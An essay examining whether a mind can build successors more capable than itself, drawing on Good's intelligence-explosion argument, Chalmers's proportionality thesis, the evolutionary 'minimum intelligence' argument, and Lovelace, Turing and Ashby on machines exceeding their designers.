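# Whether an intelligence can build successors more capable than itself

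## What it means to build something more capable than oneself

A builder can be a person, a group, a civilisation or a machine. Some builders make things that do a job better than the builders can. Since the late 1940s, mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have argued over whether a builder can make a mind better than its own, whether that mind could then do the same, and whether the series would ever end.

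Some chess programmers have written programs that play better than they do. Robert Hyatt, who wrote Cray Blitz and Crafty, recalled in Treat's May 2019 forum thread *Authors of chess engines getting crushed by their creations* that in the early 1980s he might win one game in a hundred against Cray Blitz. Five years later, he said, he won none, and that had not changed since. Another programmer in the thread, rated about 1500 himself, took his program to the local chess club in 1999, where it beat a few players rated between 1700 and 2100. These are recollections, but the other programmers in the thread found nothing odd in them.

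Whether the chess program Cray Blitz had surpassed Hyatt depends on the measure. By his own account, he was winning one game in a hundred against it when their US Chess Federation ratings were roughly equal. There is much more room for confusion when comparing minds than when comparing skill at a single board game.

### What the program has surpassed

A system that beats its builder at one task may have no general ability. Crafty, for example, only plays chess. Some writers doubt that a general comparison makes sense. In an essay discussed in The New Atlantis, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. *A Taxonomy of Minds*, a list of possible minds on his blog The Technium, starts from the related idea that being better in some dimensions makes a mind worse in others.

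Kelly may be right about that, but the question about building remains. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restates it without the word "intelligence". He asks whether a builder can make a system that has more of a given capacity than the builder does, where the capacity can be any that is comparable between systems, such as programming ability. It then matters a good deal whether other abilities rise with the chosen one. Chalmers leaves that open, though he finds it more plausible that the capacity to do science would rise than that the capacity to be happy would.

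Hyatt also played chess without Crafty, the program he wrote. How well he can play that way is his unaided ability. With Crafty running beside the board, he would play at least as well as Crafty by copying its moves. Tools routinely outdo their builders' unaided ability, and a tool that did not would seldom be worth making.

Comparing the new system with a builder that has tools is harder. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding reports the software engineer Ramez Naam's point that people already use their latest technology to build the next generation of it. Vinding adds that new tools come from an enormous stock of existing tools and then tend to join it. But if the new system counts as one of the builder's tools, it can never be more capable than the builder, because the builder can use it to do anything it can do (as long as the system does what the builder wants). The system can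 come out ahead only if it is compared with the builder using the tools it had before the system existed.

The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted in Mind Matters (2018), argued that a single human brain cannot design an intelligence greater than itself, because none of the billions of brains so far has done so. A critic in *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, an online discussion of Chollet's essay, answered that the same reasoning would count against solving any unsolved problem. That objection seems right. But even if Chollet's claim about lone brains is true, it may matter little, since hardly anyone builds a complicated thing alone. Hyatt himself credits better hardware for the later strength of an old and simple search method. In the same thread, Christopher Whittington objected to the word "creations" because later engine authors follow a recipe somebody else proved.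 On a generous count, Crafty's builders include chip makers and earlier chess programmers.

Chollet also makes a stronger claim, quoted on the blog Morning Coffee, that even superhuman AIs, developed collectively by people over centuries, could not develop AI greater than themselves. Yet according to Crivello's summary in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet also holds that intelligence is already expanding recursively at the level of civilisation, at a roughly linear pace. The two claims are consistent only if a civilisation that makes itself more intelligent does not count as building something more capable than itself, and it is not obvious why it shouldn't count.

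The ambiguity affects the other side as well. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, quotes the premise Chollet attacks, that a first "seed AI" with general problem-solving abilities slightly above those of humans starts to design better AIs. "Above those of humans" could mean above the abilities of one person or above the combined abilities of everyone who works on AI, which is a much higher bar.

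Finally, Crafty beats Hyatt at chess but cannot write a chess program. A successor is a system that can take over its builder's work, including the work of building, and by that definition no chess engine is Hyatt's successor. A system might outdo its builder at many tasks and still not qualify, since, as Chalmers notes, more intelligent systems need not be better designers. He also allows that a system far below human level overall, but able to design better systems, could start a series that later passes humans. He knows of no practical example, and considers humans the clearest case of a builder with this capacity.

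### Good's argument of 1965

The best-known case for a long series of successors comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good had described the idea by 1959, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), and an early version appears in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). There he observed that computer programs had already found some proofs better than those their programmers would have thought of. His example was a proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, which treats the triangle as congruent to its own mirror image. He then imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at greater expense, that of a baby, and then that of a baby Newton. The next steps would be to educate the machine, teach it its own construction, and ask it to design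 a larger and more economical one.

The version that everyone quotes is from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. With the steps that Chalmers supplies, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any that people can design.
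4. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, that machine could design one better than itself.
5. The next machine could do the same, and so could the one after it.
6. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make.

Good made the last step conditional on the machine being docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Gizmodo prints this condition, but Chalmers leaves it out when he quotes the passage.

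The disputed premise is that a better mind is better at designing machines. Good's wording makes this true by definition for the first machine, because a machine that could not design machines better than people can would not be ultraintelligent. Whether people can build a machine that meets such a demanding definition remains an open question. The definition also compares the first machine only with people, so it doesn't establish that the second machine is a better designer than the first, which step 5 requires.

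Chalmers calls the missing assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In his notation, G is how much of some capacity a system has, and G′ is the highest G that the system can give to something it makes. A system can build something more capable than itself when its G′ is greater than its G. Under the thesis, if one system has more G than another, its G′ is greater by at least the same ratio.

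Suppose people have a capability of 100 and can make a machine with a capability of 110. The thesis implies that this machine can make one of at least 121, which can make one of at least 133, and so on. Without the thesis, the best machine that the 110 machine can make might be 112, 110, or only 90.

Chalmers lists three ways the thesis could fail: intelligence might have an upper limit, the gains might shrink from one generation to the next, or intelligence might not correlate closely with skill at design. He thinks shrinking gains are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he still finds the thesis plausible, citing the difference between Turing, who designed a computer, and the average person, who designs nothing of importance. This example is weak support because it credits Turing with a machine that many people helped create, and because it compares humans with one another,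 while the thesis has to hold for systems nobody has yet seen. Chalmers also concedes that the argument depends on how intelligence is measured. For any measure on which it succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one, on which it fails.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the same premise as a question about returns on investment, asking how much further ability to improve minds a mind gains by working to improve them. His three scenarios, fizzle, combustion and explosion, correspond to low, moderate and high returns. He offers them as positions to test, and says that nobody understands the space of possible minds well enough to calculate which is correct.

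### Kelly's five kinds of mind

Good's argument has only one kind of builder in it, a designer. Kelly's classification in The Technium's *The Landscape of Possible Intelligences* is wider. He distinguishes:

1. a mind that can imagine or identify a greater mind;
2. a mind that can imagine a greater mind but cannot design one;
3. a mind that can design a greater mind;
4. a mind that can create a greater mind which itself creates a greater mind, and so on;
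5. a mind that cannot design a greater mind but can create a platform on which one emerges.

Humans can clearly imagine a greater mind, but Kelly thinks it is unknown whether they can design one. Designing one might not start a series of increasingly capable minds, because a mind may produce something smarter than itself that is still not smart enough to produce the next. This is the gap in Good's step 5. Kelly suspects that there may be several such levels, and that certain minds cannot get past some of them.

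Kelly added the fifth kind after conversations with George Dyson, a historian of technology. Their example was the web and Google, in which they believed an intelligence was forming without a designer, though Kelly conceded that it was still rather dim. Biological evolution is a better example because, as Chalmers points out, it produced human intelligence without forethought. People can also use this mechanism deliberately. In machine learning, they write a learning procedure and let a system acquire its abilities by running that procedure in a suitable environment. Chalmers thought this sort of route more promising than writing an intelligent program by hand. Setting up the conditions in which a successor can develop counts as building it in the sense that matters here, so a proof that no mind can design a greater one would not show that no mind can build one.

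### The threshold and the ceiling

Kelly writes of a "threshold of bootstrapping intelligence". He says most people assume that ants and chimpanzees are below it, and some assume that humans are above it, but nobody knows where it is. The successor threshold is the lowest level of ability at which a builder can make a more capable successor. In Chalmers's notation, it is the lowest G at which G′ is greater than G. Unlike the figures of 110 and 121, this threshold does not depend on the choice of scale, because stretching or squeezing a scale does not change which of two systems ranks higher. It does depend on the builder, and a lone human could be below the threshold while a civilisation is above it.

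The idea goes back at least to a 1948 lecture by the mathematician John von Neumann. His *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* describes a minimum level of complication below which automata can produce only automata less complicated than themselves. Above that level, they can reproduce themselves or even construct "higher entities". This resembles a threshold for designing better minds, but it is not yet one, because his measure is complication and his automata build from instructions that somebody has supplied.

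In a chain of successors, where each system builds the next, a ceiling is a level of ability above which no system in the chain can build a successor. Good used the word slightly differently in his 1962 essay, for a limit on machine intelligence that would leave machines useful for retrieving information but uninspired at most other things. He thought it "odds on" that no such limit existed. If one did, he suggested, it might last only until specially bred human geniuses worked on the problem, which would mean getting past the ceiling by changing the builder.

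### Three claims to test

Sceptics make three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that no maker can build something more capable than itself. The second is that a developing intelligence, such as an evolving species, stops at the successor threshold or barely above it. The third is that successor-building eventually reaches a limit. Each claim could be true while the other two are false, as invented numbers can show.

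Imagine a world in which a builder can never give a system more than nine tenths of its own ability. People at 100 can make machines at 90, and a species that evolution had carried to 200 could make machines at 180. No maker exceeds itself. But there is no threshold for an evolving species to stop at, and evolution may carry it on upwards indefinitely. Nor does a ceiling bring any chain of improving successors to an end, because none ever starts. (Read literally, the definition of a ceiling is met at every level in this world. The claim says something separate only about chains that have got going.)

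Now suppose the threshold is 100. A species evolves to exactly 100, builds a successor at 110, and develops no further itself. The successor builds one at 121, and the chain continues with no ceiling on capability. The developing intelligence does stop at the threshold, yet every maker builds something more capable than itself.

In a third world, the threshold is again 100, but the species reaches 140 before it builds anything. Its successor is at 170 and builds another at 180. No builder at 180 or above can make anything more capable than itself. This chain therefore has a ceiling, even though the species was well past the threshold and two builders in a row made something more capable than themselves.

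Hyatt's lost chess games bear only on the claim that no maker can build something more capable than itself. They refute the broadest form of that claim, which covers any task and considers only the builder's unaided ability. Anyone who still defends the claim has to say it was always about general ability, builders with all their earlier tools, whole civilisations, or the work of building. A chess result doesn't settle any of those versions.

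## The argument that intelligence stops at the lowest level able to build its successor

The minimum-level argument is the case for thinking that a developing intelligence stops at the successor threshold, or barely above it. It draws on human evolution, and most versions concern the ability to start a technological civilisation, not the ability to build a better mind. It runs:

1. Natural selection raises the intelligence of a lineage slowly.
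2. At some level of intelligence, a species becomes able to start a technological civilisation.
3. Once it has started one, its culture and technology change far faster than its genes.
4. So the species gets from its first farms to advanced machines with almost the same brains it had at the start.
5. So the species that builds the successor is close to the minimum level for doing so.

Technically Exists' *How intelligent are we?* (2018), a blog post, gives figures for these steps. Evolution took about 50 million years to get from the brains of rat-like creatures to brains like a chimpanzee's, but only about 5 million more to reach human brains. Farming began roughly 12,000 years ago, so selection has had almost no time to act since. The post also argues that if less intelligence had been enough to start a civilisation, some less intelligent ancestor would have started one, and its members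 would be the ones asking how intelligent they are.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known wording in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* (quoted in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*). He suggests that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and that they fill this niche because they got there first. The LessWrong post *whestler's shortform* calls human intelligence the "minimum viable general intelligence" and cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines find abstract reasoning easier than perception and movement. Its author, whestler, sees humans as superbly adapted to the physical world, with a crude capacity for logic added on. We would expect this imbalance in a species new to abstract thought, but a species far above the minimum might have it too.

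A bolder conjecture is that evolution cannot take any species much beyond the level of intelligence at which technological progress begins, if such progress removes the pressure for higher intelligence. A harsher environment might require more intelligence before a civilisation could start, so some evolved aliens could be cleverer than humans, but not much cleverer. The conjecture covers only the innate ability of average members of a species, without implants or gene editing.

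### Starting a civilisation and building a successor

The argument usually gives too little support for the step from starting a civilisation to building a successor. Suppose that a species needs an innate ability of 100 to start a civilisation and 120 to build a mind more capable than its own. Selection raises the species to 100, then culture takes over from selection and innate ability stays 20 points short. The species has stopped at the lowest level able to start a civilisation, and it may never build a successor.

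Culture might make up the difference. The evolutionary neurobiologist Mark Changizi argues that language, writing and music evolved culturally into forms that suited existing brains, and that modern human abilities rest on a fairly small biological advantage over other apes. If he is right, minds at level 100 with several thousand years of accumulated science might do what a lone mind at level 120 could not, though the minimum-level argument doesn't show that they will.

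### What set the date of the first cities

In his 2009 essay *Superintelligence*, which shares its title with his later book, Bostrom called human brain power "arguably" the chief limit on how fast civilisation develops. If brain power also limited when civilisation began, civilisation should have appeared soon after brains became good enough. Douglas Reay disputes this in the LessWrong post *How minimal is our intelligence?* (2012), arguing that climate, crops and diet determined when the first cities appeared.

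A city needs food that will last through a famine, and grain keeps for years, while bananas do not. By Reay's account, farmers in the Fertile Crescent had a wider choice of grains than anyone else. They stored grain in crude stone pits around 9500 BCE and, by 6000 BCE, in raised buildings with sealed pots, which could keep 80 tons of wheat in good condition for four years or more. All of this was possible only after the climate settled following the last glacial period, about 12,000 years ago. Reay takes Ur as his first city. Archaeologists would more often choose nearby Uruk, but he points out that the same facts about grain apply to all the Sumerian cities.

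If people already had the brains for farming, they should have farmed during the previous warm period, which Reay dates to between 130,000 and 110,000 years ago. Reay answers that brain development requires a fatty acid called DHA, which people at first got from fish in the lakes and rivers of central Africa. About 80,000 years ago, he says, they acquired a gene that let them make it from other foods, and only then could they spread to the Fertile Crescent. This part of his case looks weak, because some people had come close to the Fertile Crescent before he says the gene appeared. Human fossils from the caves of Skhul and Qafzeh, in what is now Israel, are roughly 100,000 years old.

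If the gene is not the explanation, there are at least two others. Brains may have improved during the 100,000 years between the warm periods, as defenders of the minimum-level argument would expect. Or populations may have been too small and scattered to keep skills, which can be lost when the few people who know them die. A denser population keeps more of its inventions, and these let it grow denser still.

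The repeated invention of farming is better evidence for Reay's conclusion than the gene is. In the millennia after the last glacial period, people took up farming independently in the Fertile Crescent, China, Mexico, the Andes and New Guinea, among other places. These populations probably inherited the necessary brains from common ancestors and could start farming once the climate changed, since it would be a strange coincidence if they had all evolved such brains separately at about the same time. People reached New Guinea around 50,000 years ago, so on this reasoning the ability to invent farming is at least that old. Farming is not civilisation, but the peoples of Mexico and the Andes also went on to build cities without help from Sumer.

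So people were probably intelligent enough before the other requirements were met. How much this weakens the minimum-level argument depends on how much more intelligent they became in the meantime.

### A model of overshoot

Overshoot is how far above the successor threshold the first builder to cross it stands. If the thresholds for civilisation and for building a successor coincide, a simple model gives its size:

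overshoot = rate of gain × delay

The delay is the time between crossing the threshold and the end of selection for greater intelligence. For example, if the distance from chimpanzee to human is 100 points and evolution covered it steadily in 5 million years, intelligence rose by one point every 50,000 years.

| When humans became able to start a civilisation | Delay in years | Overshoot in points |
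|---|---|---|
| When farming began | 12,000 | 0.24 |
| Before people reached New Guinea | 50,000 | 1 |
| By the start of the previous warm period | 130,000 | 2.6 |
| When the oldest known *Homo sapiens* fossils formed | 300,000 | 6 |

Even if people have been able to start a civilisation for as long as there have been people, they have gained only about six points since. Reay can therefore be right about the first cities while Bostrom is roughly right about where humans stand. (Putting the split from chimpanzees at 7 million years ago, as many estimates do, cuts every figure in the last column by more than a quarter.)

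The argument's weakest assumption is that intelligence rose at a steady rate. Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence* notes that a human cortex, laid flat, would cover four sheets of typing paper and a chimpanzee's only one, but says that quantity alone doesn't fully explain human intelligence. It argues that some specialisation, such as the one for language, allowed a "quantum leap" in cleverness. If that leap was worth 30 points and carried our ancestors over the threshold, they could have overshot it by almost 30 points at once, however soon they started farming.

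Selection may also have sped up recently. One reply to whestler mentions a study that found significant evolution in West Eurasia over the last 14,000 years. That evolution may not have raised intelligence, though, and even at twenty times the long-run rate, intelligence would have risen only about five points in 12,000 years.

A more serious problem is that culture may develop very slowly near the threshold. A reply to whestler suggests that a minimal intelligence might take millions or even billions of years to get from harnessing electricity to building the first computer. Natural selection could keep raising the species' intelligence all that time. Its intelligence would then stop rising at the level where culture begins to change faster than genes, which could be well above the lowest level at which it could eventually have built a successor.

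Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that a species at the threshold would need 5 million years to build a successor, and that each extra point of intelligence doubles its speed. Evolution still adds a point every 50,000 years. The species does 1 per cent of the work in its first 50,000 years, then 2 per cent, then 4, 8, 16 and 32, for a total of 63 per cent after 300,000 years. It finishes during the next 50,000, about six points above the threshold. But if doubling the speed takes ten extra points, the species finishes about 30 points above, which is too far to be called "barely above the threshold".

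### Other reasons for intelligence to stop rising

The model also assumes that selection was still raising intelligence when people crossed the threshold. Skulls give some reason to doubt this, since Neanderthals, who died out about 40,000 years ago, had brains about as large as those of modern people. Brain size is a crude guide to intelligence, but brains use a lot of energy. Reay puts the human brain at 2 per cent of body weight and 20 per cent of oxygen consumption. Selection may have stopped raising intelligence when the benefits of a cleverer brain no longer outweighed the need for more food.

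Other limits are possible. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* asks whether brains made of neurons are approaching a hard physical limit. Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* describes a social limit. Smarter primates are better at cheating, and small groups give them less opportunity to cheat, so chimpanzees and bonobos rarely live in groups of more than a hundred, while baboon groups can reach a couple of hundred. Humans don't fit this explanation well, because they are smarter than chimpanzees and cooperate in far larger groups.

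If a limit of this kind stopped intelligence from rising, it did so at a level unrelated to the ability to start a civilisation. Humans might be near the minimum needed for civilisation by chance, or they might have been well above it for a very long time. Technically Exists considers it unlikely that this minimum would also be the most intelligence that physics allows. That seems right, but a limit on what evolution can do with neurons and calories could be much lower than a limit from physics.

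A species can also be intelligent enough for civilisation but lack something else it requires. The biologist E. O. Wilson listed "preadaptations" that preceded human civilisation, the first of which was life on land. Scientific American's *Universality of Preadaptation for the Human Condition* expresses doubt that anyone can yet rule out a technological species in the sea. But if Wilson is right about land, a sea-dwelling species could keep gaining intelligence for 20 million years with no civilisation to interrupt it, which at the human rate would add 400 points. This is a problem for the conjecture that the minimum is also the maximum, because the conjecture requires intelligence to be the last ingredient to arrive in every case.

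That conjecture also stops applying once a species can edit its own genes. According to *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's book, genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. A civilisation that did this before it built a machine successor would have deliberately raised its intelligence above the minimum needed to build one.

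### Average and exceptional members

Members of a species differ in intelligence, and a few of them do most of the inventing, though the argument so far has treated each species as having a single level. A study cited in *SRG 4* found that even among students in the top 1 per cent for quantitative ability, test performance predicted differences in their later careers.

Suppose some crucial invention requires one person who scores at least 145 on a scale like that of IQ tests, which has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If ability follows a bell curve, about one person in 740 is that able. A band of 50 people will usually have nobody who can make the invention, while a region of 100,000 will have about 135 people who can. A population can therefore cross the threshold by growing, with no change in the average person's brain.

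This makes the meaning of "the stupidest possible species" less clear. In the example, the average person is 45 points below the level the invention requires and benefits by copying it, while a rare person at 160 is 15 points above that level. Even if the minimum-level argument is right about the population, we can infer very little from it about the people most likely to build a successor. Population size also matters, though most versions of the argument leave it out. A large species with modest average ability could start a civilisation before a smaller, cleverer one.

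### Machines arrive in larger steps

Evolution raises intelligence in tiny steps. At one point every 50,000 years and 25 years per generation, the average gain is 0.0005 points per generation, so no species is likely to go far past the threshold in one generation. Each new AI system that people build may be much better than the last. The first system to cross the threshold can therefore overshoot it by up to a whole step, even if it starts building a successor immediately.

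Suppose a developer's systems score 70, 85, 100 and 115 on some scale of ability. If a system needs 101 to build its successor, the first one able to do so overshoots by 14 points. If it needs 114, the overshoot is one point. When the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between two systems, the average overshoot is half a step, or 7.5 points here. Delay increases the overshoot. If the developer makes two more systems before letting any of them build, or if the systems scoring 115 and 130 decline to build, the first system to build its successor will score 145.

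The size of a step matters only in relation to where the threshold is. Yudkowsky notes that Good's ultraintelligent machine could start a chain of successors but is far more capable than necessary. In 2013, his own range for the threshold was still very wide. At the low end was an improved optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, which he thought would fall far short. At the high end was an AI with John von Neumann's ability, working faster and on more lines of research at once than any human designer. His median guess was somewhere in between, and he said it rested mostly on ignorance.

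Yudkowsky also argues that the threshold depends on how much a system searches as well as on how intelligent it is. He cites an estimate that between 10^30 and 10^40 organisms lived before evolution produced humans. Human engineers try far fewer designs but choose them far better. A machine less intelligent than a computer scientist might therefore build something better than itself if it could test enough candidates. It could also use each improvement in its next search, whereas in evolution the intelligence of *Homo erectus* never helped to choose the next mutation. If this is right, buying more computers can take a system over the threshold with no change to its program, and the step can be large if the purchase is large enough.

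The biological argument works because natural selection is so slow that it adds almost nothing to intelligence once culture begins. AI developers work at the pace of culture, so there is no similar reason to expect the first machine that can build its successor to be only slightly above the minimum intelligence required.

### How capable the successor would be

Suppose the minimum-level argument is correct and the builder is just over the threshold. If the capability of the best thing a builder can make (G′ in Chalmers's notation) rises smoothly with the builder's own capability, this builder can make a successor only slightly more capable than itself.

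How far the successor exceeds its builder depends on how steeply G′ rises. Suppose that the threshold is 100 and that a successor's lead over its builder is half the builder's lead over the threshold. A builder at 101 then makes a successor at 101.5, and a builder at 114 makes one at 121. If the successor's lead is instead ten times the builder's lead over the threshold, the builder at 101 makes a successor at 111. And if G′ jumps at the threshold, perhaps because a builder above it can make one crucial discovery, the first successor could be at 500. The minimum-level argument gives no reason to prefer any of these cases.

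Even the smooth case is less restrictive for humans than it looks. The argument is about the brains people had when civilisation began, but what people can build depends on what their civilisation has learned since. A species whose brains were barely good enough for farming may have thousands of years of science and a worldwide chip industry by the time it builds a successor. Its engineers also don't have to fit that successor inside a skull or run it on the energy a forager can get from food.

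## Whether a maker can put into a thing more than it has

The minimum-level argument depends on the premise that a builder above some threshold can make a more capable successor. An older argument is that this is impossible because nothing can give what it does not have. On this view, a maker must already have any ability its machine has, so a chain of successors could only decline in ability.

René Descartes gave the idea its best-known form in the third of his *Meditations* (1641). He held that there must be at least as much reality in the "efficient and total cause" of a thing as in the thing itself. A stone, for instance, can come only from something that contains everything in the stone, in the same form or a higher one. Descartes used the principle to argue that God exists. He reasoned that he was finite but had an idea of an infinite being, so something infinite must have given him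 the idea.

Descartes's principle that a cause must have at least as much reality as its effect gives little reason to doubt that people could build machines cleverer than themselves. When Thomas Hobbes asked whether reality comes in degrees, Descartes answered that a substance has more of it than a property does, and an infinite substance more than a finite one. Being better at chess doesn't place a machine higher on that scale. But Descartes also held that the more perfect cannot come from the less perfect, and the critics whose objections Marin Mersenne collected challenged that claim. They argued that sun, rain and earth, which are lifeless, produce flies, which are alive. Their biology was wrong, since flies come from other flies. Descartes replied that either flies have no perfection that lifeless things lack, or sun, rain and earth are not their total cause.

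Anyone can defend the principle against any counterexample by adding to the cause whatever seemed to be missing. But then the principle no longer limits the maker, because the engineer is only one part of a learning machine's total cause, which also includes everything the machine learned from.

The argument from design needs a similar premise. William Paley argued in *Natural Theology* (1802) that a watch found on a heath must have had a watchmaker, and that living things must have had a designer for the same reason. He imagined a watch that makes other watches, and thought it would increase our admiration for whoever designed the first. Each watch would pass on the design without adding to it. Roger Conant, who edited the papers of the English psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, identifies the premise in his introduction to the chapter *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*.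 It is the supposedly self-evident truth that a machine cannot show more design than its designer put into it.

In his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), David Hume gave a reason to doubt that a maker can put into a thing only what the maker has. A dull carpenter can build a fine ship by copying an art that others improved over many ages of trial and error. Such a ship contains more design than its builder thought of, some of it learned from earlier ships that sank.

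### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

Ada Lovelace applied the idea to computers in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She wrote that the engine could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace's objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He responded to the claim that machines never do anything new by asking who can be sure that his own original work did not grow from what he was taught. He also rejected the claim that machines never surprise us, saying that they often surprised him, usually because he had worked out too hastily what they would do. He thought this claim rested on a mistake common among philosophers and mathematicians, who assume that a mind presented with a fact sees all its consequences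 at once, when in fact people can order a calculation without knowing its result.

Turing also proposed building a machine with something like a child's mind and then educating it. He estimated that a program good enough for his imitation game might need about a billion binary digits, which would take 60 programmers 50 years to write at his own pace of a thousand digits a day. A teacher doesn't have to write the digits, and Turing expected that teachers would often have little idea what was going on inside the machine. He had already told Ashby in a 1946 letter that a computer could "try out variations of behaviour and accept or reject them" (quoted by Greif in *The Action of the Brain*, 2018).

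Arthur Samuel wrote a program that learned to play checkers far better than he did. The mathematician Norbert Wiener thought such programs showed that machines could develop strategies their programmers had not foreseen. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he noted that people find chess and checkers interesting because, unlike tic-tac-toe, neither game has a complete theory. A programmer therefore has no complete theory to give the machine.

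Samuel disagreed, even though the program was beating him. In a reply in *Science* the same year, he insisted that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He counted everything that follows from his instructions as something he had put in. By that standard, anyone who writes down the axioms of geometry has also put in every theorem, including those that took mathematicians two thousand years to find. Samuel's claim may be true, but a program can still beat its author.

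Kevin Kelly restates the puzzle in The Technium's *The Paradox of Up-Creation*. Puppets can't breathe and statues don't reproduce, so people feel that a maker's genius is lost in the making. Kelly uses "up-creation" for cases where the creation exceeds its maker. He sees only two explanations for the extra ability and finds neither satisfying. Either it comes from nothing, or it trickles down from some greater intelligence built into the universe. He leaves out the possibility that it comes from the ordinary world in which the new thing is tried out.

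### Ashby on selection

Ashby defended that possibility in two papers, *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* (1952) and *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956). He had been working on it since at least 1951, when he was making notes on chess and evolution as information amplifiers, according to *Chess*, an index to his journal on ashby.info.

The 1956 paper starts from the idea that solving a problem means selecting an answer from a set of candidates. Producing the candidates is easy. Ashby takes a 13-symbol equation from trigonometry. If each symbol could be any of 50 signs, there are about 2^73 possible strings, so about 73 binary digits are enough to encode this one. A molecule of air also produces a string of binary digits if we record whether it turns left or right at each collision. By Ashby's calculation, the molecules in one cubic centimetre of air produce the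 code for the equation over a hundred thousand times a second. A doodling child might also write the equation down, along with any number of false ones. After some mathematical training, the child stops writing the false ones, and so becomes less productive and more selective.

Ashby then argues that a person can cause more selection than he performs. He compares the critics to medieval engineers, who must often have said that no machine could give out more work than a man put in. A stoker keeps a whole factory running by shovelling coal into a furnace. Energy is conserved throughout, but the burning coal supplies far more of it than his arms do. Similarly, a gardener selects one sieve from a few, and the sieve then separates thousands of stones from the soil.

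Ashby's numerical example is less convincing. He picks one of two plumbers, Green over Brown, a choice of one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, a choice of 15.6 bits. But the name "Green" already singles out one entry in 50,000 for anyone holding the directory. Much of the apparent gain comes from measuring the same choice against a short list and then against a long one.

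Ashby's homeostat is better evidence. It had four units, each with a magnetic needle, and each unit affected the others through electrical feedback. Whenever the needles failed to settle in the middle, the machine switched to another of about 300,000 combinations of settings, which Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. A bystander could rewire it in any way, and it would keep switching settings until the needles settled again. Picking one combination out of 300,000 is a choice of about 18 bits, and Ashby didn't make that choice, because he didn't know which combinations would work. He supplied a check, which is a way to distinguish good candidates from bad ones without having to produce them.

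Ashby's 1952 paper applies this to chess. In Conant's summary, a machine that can use information from its own experience can eventually show more design than its designer put into it. The true designer is then the person together with the environment. Ashby could accept Descartes's principle about total causes because he denied only that the person is the total cause.

By the same reasoning, a machine that learns nothing stays at its designer's level. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* gives the example of a computer that can play no better than its programmer, because the programmer listed every good move for it. Even this computer might win a match, since it never forgets the list or gets tired. A program that examines more moves than its programmer could, and remembers what worked, is not limited to the programmer's level.

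### A count in bits

An invented game has 1,000 positions, each with 32 legal moves. Exactly one move in each position is best, and the best moves follow no pattern. Naming one of 32 moves takes 5 bits, so a full table of best moves takes 5,000 bits. The designer of a machine that plays the game knows the best move in 400 positions. She writes those moves into the machine, along with a short rule to try the moves one by one in any other position and keep the one that proves best.

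| What the finished machine contains | Source | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Best moves in 400 positions | Designer | 2,000 |
| The learning rule | Designer | 300 |
| Best moves in 600 positions | Play | 3,000 |

The designer, playing by herself and guessing where she doesn't know, would find the best move in about 419 of the 1,000 positions, while her machine ends up finding it in all of them. The 3,000 bits from play are outside information, which is information that a system gets from data, experiment or play and that its builder did not have.

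The machine gets this information through trials. If each trial shows only whether the move was best, the machine needs about 16.5 trials per position, or 9,900 in all, and learns about 0.3 bits from each. If each test could instead rule out half the remaining moves, five tests would find the best move in a position, and 3,000 would do so for the whole game. Ashby pointed out that no yes-or-no test can do better than this halving. A real game is harder to learn from, because a win or a loss comes only after dozens of moves and doesn't show which of them mattered.

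The designer supplied 2,300 of the 5,300 bits here, but such shares are not always well defined. In a journal note listed by ashby.info, Ashby observed that the fraction of a machine due to its designer is meaningful only if no variety is lost on the way. If the designer had also let the machine rediscover moves she already knew, those bits would have had two sources, and dividing them would be arbitrary.

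Ashby thought the serious objection to his method was the time it would take. Suppose a solution has a thousand parts and each part can take a hundred values. Testing every combination at one a second would take about 10^1992 years, and testing a trillion a second would still take about 10^1980. But if the machine can test each part separately, it has only 100,000 values to try, which takes a little over a day. So selection by machine is practical only when problems have some structure. It helps if the parts can be solved separately, or if a small change to a candidate usually makes only a small change to how well it works. Ashby expected most natural and social problems to be like this. He thought chess was unusually bad, because moving a rook one square can turn a won position into a lost one.

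### The part of the claim that is true

In one precise sense, a machine cannot add anything to what goes into it. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols y, written K(y), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed general-purpose computer print y and then stop. A string of a million zeros has a low K because a few instructions will print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K close to a million, because the shortest way to describe it is to write it out.

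Now suppose that a program p, which is |p| bits long, runs on an input x and produces an output y. Then

K(y) ≤ |p| + K(x) + c

where c is a constant that depends on the computer but not on p, x or y. To prove this, take the shortest program that prints x, which by definition is K(x) bits long. Put p next to it, and add a fixed routine that runs the first program and then feeds its output to p. The result is a program that prints y, and its length is the right-hand side. The shortest program for y cannot be longer than that. (The programs must be written so that the computer can tell where one ends and the next begins.)

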